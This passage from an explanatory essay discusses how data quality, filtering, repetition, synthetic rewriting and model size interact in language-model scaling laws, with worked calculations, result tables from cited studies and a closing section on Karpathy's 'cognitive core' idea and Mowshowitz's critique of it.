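Data quality, meaning how much a token of data improves a model, can rise in two ways. The text can be cleaner and more relevant, without advertising, garbled characters or pages with no clear subject, or it can include more of the reasoning. The printed windmill solution is clean, correct and relevant, so a filter should keep it, but it leaves out the search that led to the halving line. Tao's comment thread includes misreadings and abandoned ideas, so the same filter might well score it lower. Most research on quality and size is about cleanliness, which a program can score far more easily than missing reasoning.

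### The scaling formula

The usual starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on text the model has not trained on, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the other terms. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because language is unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent the patterns in the text, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by training on too little text. Researchers find the constants by training many models and fitting the curve.

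One published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should then have a loss of

1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

A model ten times as large would reduce the middle term to 0.16 but would not change the 0.54, which only more or better data can reduce.

The formula treats all tokens alike. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean data and lower for damaged data:

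L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(Dᵇ · Qᵍ)

They trained a small language model on between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of web text, after damaging up to half of the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. Q was the share of documents left intact, and the fitted values of g and b were both about 0.40. The last term is therefore close to B/(D · Q)⁰·⁴, which means that damaging half of the documents harms the model about as much as deleting them. This undercuts their reading of an exponent below 1 as a sign that models tolerate damage well. Translation models were more tolerant, and damaging half of their sentence pairs was like losing 38 percent of the data.

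If half of the 20 billion tokens in the earlier example were worthless, the data term would rise from 0.54 to 0.65. To make up for this, the model with 1 billion parameters would need to be 3.2 times as large, and a model with 10 billion parameters 38 times as large. Above about 27 billion parameters, no increase would be enough, because the entire loss from limited model size is then smaller than the loss added by the worthless tokens. A larger model is therefore a good substitute for clean text only when the original model is small relative to its data. This calculation uses the original formula because Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one size of model for each task.

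Data quality can also affect other parts of the scaling law. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes the floor E depend on how much of the training text a language model has rewritten, because a model trained on one kind of text will keep making some errors on another. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) puts quality in the exponent, so better data reduces the error faster with each new example.

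The formula is harder to apply to text that includes more of the reasoning. L is an average over all tokens, and the answers to hard problems contribute very little to it. Adding the missing steps also changes the text, so the losses before and after are hard to compare. Researchers can still express a gain as extra data. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that added thoughts reduced the tokens needed for a given test score to a third. But this result does not give a general rate for converting added reasoning into extra data. On the parity of 50 bits, no realistic number of bare answers would replace a modest number of examples with steps.

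### Why the best filter depends on the training budget

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of this repetition on models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million pairs and used a popular filter to keep the best tenth. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tests, than the one trained on all the pairs. After about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on all the pairs gave better results.

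For language models, the standard estimate of what repetition is worth comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and fitted

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R* came out at about 15. Up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but U tokens can never be worth more than 16U, however often the model sees them.

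A developer with a pool of 100 billion tokens can train on the whole pool or on only the best tenth, repeating those 10 billion tokens as necessary. The table gives D′ for each choice. The last column shows how many average tokens one token from the best tenth must be worth for filtering to be the better choice.

| Tokens of training | Best tenth | Whole pool | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 billion (1 pass) | 10 billion (a random tenth) | 1.0 |
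| 100 billion | 78 billion (10 passes) | 100 billion (1 pass) | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 160 billion (100 passes) | 777 billion (10 passes) | 4.9 |

If a token from the best tenth of the data is worth 1.2 average tokens, training on that tenth alone gives better results than training on unfiltered data at 10 billion training tokens, but worse results at 100 billion. If it is worth two, filtering is better at both sizes and worse only at a trillion. A developer can also compromise by making five passes over the best fifth, which would be worth about 90 billion fresh tokens of a quality between the best tenth and the average.

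*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly the case in the middle row. It compared ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset with one pass over the dataset it came from, which was ten times as large. The filtered data did better at several training budgets, so by the formula each of its tokens was worth at least 1.3 average ones. But it did better only when the researchers increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. In a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 after a single pass over fresh text of the same quality.

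Model size comes into this because larger models memorise repeated text faster. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, an extra pass may be useless but never does harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that it can do harm. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the loss:

P · R · N/U

P is a fitted constant, so the penalty for ten passes over the same 10 billion tokens is ten times as large for a model with 10 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion.

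In the researchers' tests with scarce text, a larger model was a better use of computation than more repetition. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the older formula was a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. Under their formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model had a perplexity of 17.73, compared with 19.34 for the smaller one. Stronger weight decay also removed about 70 percent of the penalty.

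*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for a dataset of fixed size, the best number of passes over the data falls towards one as the model grows. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, a number of passes that is safe for a small model is probably safe for a large one.

*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a formula of this sort to choose mixtures of text from a pool of 500 billion tokens. The table shows how much of the training text should come from the best 5 percent of the pool.

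| Model | 300 billion tokens of training | 1 trillion tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 76% | 50% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 40% |

These are predictions, but the researchers did train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on the mixture recommended for it, and it did better than models trained on the standard mixtures they compared. As in the other results, the priority shifts from quality to variety as models get larger and training runs get longer.

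Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether enough training would make filters unnecessary. They compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any filtered version. For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw text never seemed likely to match the four looser filters. The strictest filter kept only about 2 percent of the text, or 14 million tokens, so models trained on it had to repeat it many times.

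The researchers then added extra web pages with all the words in random order, and in most cases this improved the model with 330 million parameters. Even a shuffled page puts related words, such as "France" and "Paris", near each other. Their explanation is that a large network has enough capacity to handle bad text separately from good, while a small one has to use the same capacity for both.

Developers should still filter for now, because the researchers estimate that training on the whole web crawl, 240 trillion tokens, would start to beat training on commonly filtered data only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The result is also weak evidence about reasoning, since shuffling the words of a proof keeps its vocabulary but destroys the argument.

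The advice to avoid repeating data in pretraining may not carry over to fine-tuning on reasoning traces. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repetition substantially improves a model's results when it is fine-tuned on long traces.

### Small models on refined text

The case for small models began with two projects at Microsoft in 2023. In one of them, TinyStories, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of coherent English. The stories were narrow in range as well as cleanly written, so a small network had much less to learn.

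The other project, phi-1, was a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. After training on about 7 billion tokens of selected code and machine-written textbooks, it solved 29 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test. Fine-tuning on short exercises with solutions raised its score to 50.6 percent. GPT-3.5 wrote the exercises, and they looked a lot like the test, so phi-1's success was partly distillation and partly practice on similar questions.

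Newer studies separate these causes better. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. In most versions, half of the text was good web pages and half was pages of the same kind rewritten by a small language model. The scores are averages over 12 tests.

| Training text | Score |
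|---|---|
| Good web pages only | 11.82 |
| Best filtered web dataset | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers on a page | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems with worked solutions | 15.31 |

Rewriting the good web pages in the style of Wikipedia, which mainly makes the prose cleaner, added 1.3 points to their score. Turning them into problems with worked solutions added 3.5, so adding steps seems to help more than cleaning up the prose. But rewriting the pages as tables adds few steps and did nearly as well. Part of the benefit of the problems probably comes from training on questions that resemble the tests, since one of the tests, GSM8K, consists of word problems.

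The researchers also varied the sizes of the model in training (the student) and the model that rewrote the pages, using the word-problem format.

| Rewriter | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
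| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

Here, a smaller student with better data beat a larger one. The student with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on text from the 1-billion-parameter rewriter, scored 15.31, while a student five times its size, trained on text from the weakest rewriter, scored 14.39. The comparison puts the larger student at a disadvantage, because 21 billion tokens is very little training data for a model of that size. When trained on the same text, larger students did at least as well as smaller ones in all but one case.

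Increasing the rewriter's size beyond 1 billion parameters made little difference. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic data for pretraining, reported a similar result. Rewriting with a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average score 3.3 points above the web baseline of 45.5 percent, and rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model raised it 3.7 points above that baseline.

Rewriting also helps models larger than the rewriter. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model had rewritten 32 percent of the text. The large model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections of general text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. When trained without rewritten text, it did so on only six.

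The best share of rewritten text rose with the training budget, from under 10 percent for the smallest runs to 32 percent for the largest. Rewriting uses computation that could have gone to training, but this matters less when the model being trained is much larger than the rewriter, so the rise does not mean that large models need rewritten text more. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100 percent. The researchers suggest that the rewriter had trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, in which case its pages also passed on knowledge.

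They reduced this advantage in a second experiment by using a rewriter the same size as the student, pretrained on the same 5 billion tokens. Students trained on a mixture that included its rewrites beat the best students trained on the original text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. Restating a text can therefore help even when the rewriter is no larger than the student and was trained on the same text.

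### What a small model can learn from

*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that rewriting Portuguese text helped a larger model more than a smaller one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, rewriting added 3.4 points when the original pages were good and 0.5 when they were poor. For a model with 1.1 billion, the effect was weaker and less consistent, and unmodified poor pages worked about as well as rewritten good pages. This is evidence against the idea that small models simply need refined data most. The smaller model may lack the capacity to use what rewriting adds, or may benefit more from the variety of raw text.

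A similar limit applies to reasoning traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long traces or from the traces of larger teachers, and often do better after fine-tuning on shorter, simpler chains of thought. The study recommends mixing the two kinds. Wang and colleagues also found that a model with 3 billion parameters mostly learned more from a smaller generator's thoughts than from a larger one's.

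An expert's trace can combine several operations in one line, and a step that a large model can learn may be too hard for a small one. Malach found, in an analysis of parity, that the difficulty of learning a step rises exponentially with the number of bits it combines. Mistakes also accumulate over a long trace, so a less accurate model needs shorter solutions or must check its work reliably.

The best reasoning traces for training a model depend on the model. LIMO's few hundred difficult examples could be enough because its model already knew a lot of mathematics. A smaller model, or one that knows less mathematics, might need thousands of easy examples first.

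*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), from researchers at Apple, studies student models that learn to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token, not just the text the teacher writes. A better teacher usually produces a better student, but a teacher that is too far ahead of the student can produce a worse one. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally better.

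These laws predict loss on ordinary text, so they may not apply directly to reasoning traces. The tables by Niklaus and colleagues give weak evidence of the same trend. Their smallest student did best with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter, and their two largest did best with the 12-billion-parameter rewriter. But the scores for the 2.9-billion-parameter student rise and fall by more than a point as the rewriter grows, so differences this small could be chance.

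### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks today's models are large mainly because they memorize too much. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that training both fills a network with knowledge and makes it more intelligent, and that the knowledge can get in the way. He thinks models rely on what they memorized from the internet and do badly when a task departs from it. For example, he had deliberately written a replacement for a standard component in one of his programs, but models kept trying to put the standard one in. He would like to keep only a "cognitive core", a small model that can reason and that looks up facts when it needs them, and he guessed it would need about a billion parameters. He also said most internet text is garbage, such as stock tickers and symbols, so a core trained on better text could be much smaller.

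The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agrees that carrying less knowledge makes a model cheaper to run, but predicts that the core hypothesis is wrong. He says a version of himself with the same abstract intelligence but far less knowledge would in effect be rather dumb. In his view, knowledge is part of thinking, because a person who knows more has more to connect. He is also unsure that the garbage is useless, because developers could easily filter out stock tickers, so if they leave them in, the tickers presumably help.

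Mowshowitz and Karpathy are each right about poor text for a different kind of model. Mohri and colleagues found that large models can gain from very poor text, as Mowshowitz suspected, but a core with a billion parameters is not large by this standard. A model of that size trained on raw text needed about one pass over 670 million tokens to overtake one trained on filtered text, and about ten passes over 10 billion tokens. At the scale of the whole web, a developer training such a core would do better to filter, as Karpathy wants. However, loss on web text depends partly on knowing facts, many of which a core is meant to leave out, so a higher loss would not show that the core reasoned worse.

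Some results suggest that reasoning and stored knowledge can be separated. Ruis and colleagues found that models apply the same procedure to different numbers without having seen the answers. Training on reasoning traces made K2 far better at logic puzzles while hardly changing its MMLU score. But K2 has 70 billion parameters and already stored many facts, so its result shows that a model can learn to reason without learning many new facts, not that it could reason as well after losing the old ones.

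Besides storing facts, the extra parameters let a larger network do more computation in each forward pass, so a small core would have to write out some steps that a large model can do without writing them. This could still be worthwhile, because the small core uses much less compute per token.

A direct test would train a small model on well-chosen reasoning, give it a search engine, and compare it with a large model on problems where neither is told which facts matter. None of the studies described here ran this test. Facts are easy to look up when the question names them, as when it asks for the atomic number of radon. But the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture depended on known theorems that specialists had not expected to matter. A small model could have looked up those theorems, but only after identifying them as possibly relevant.
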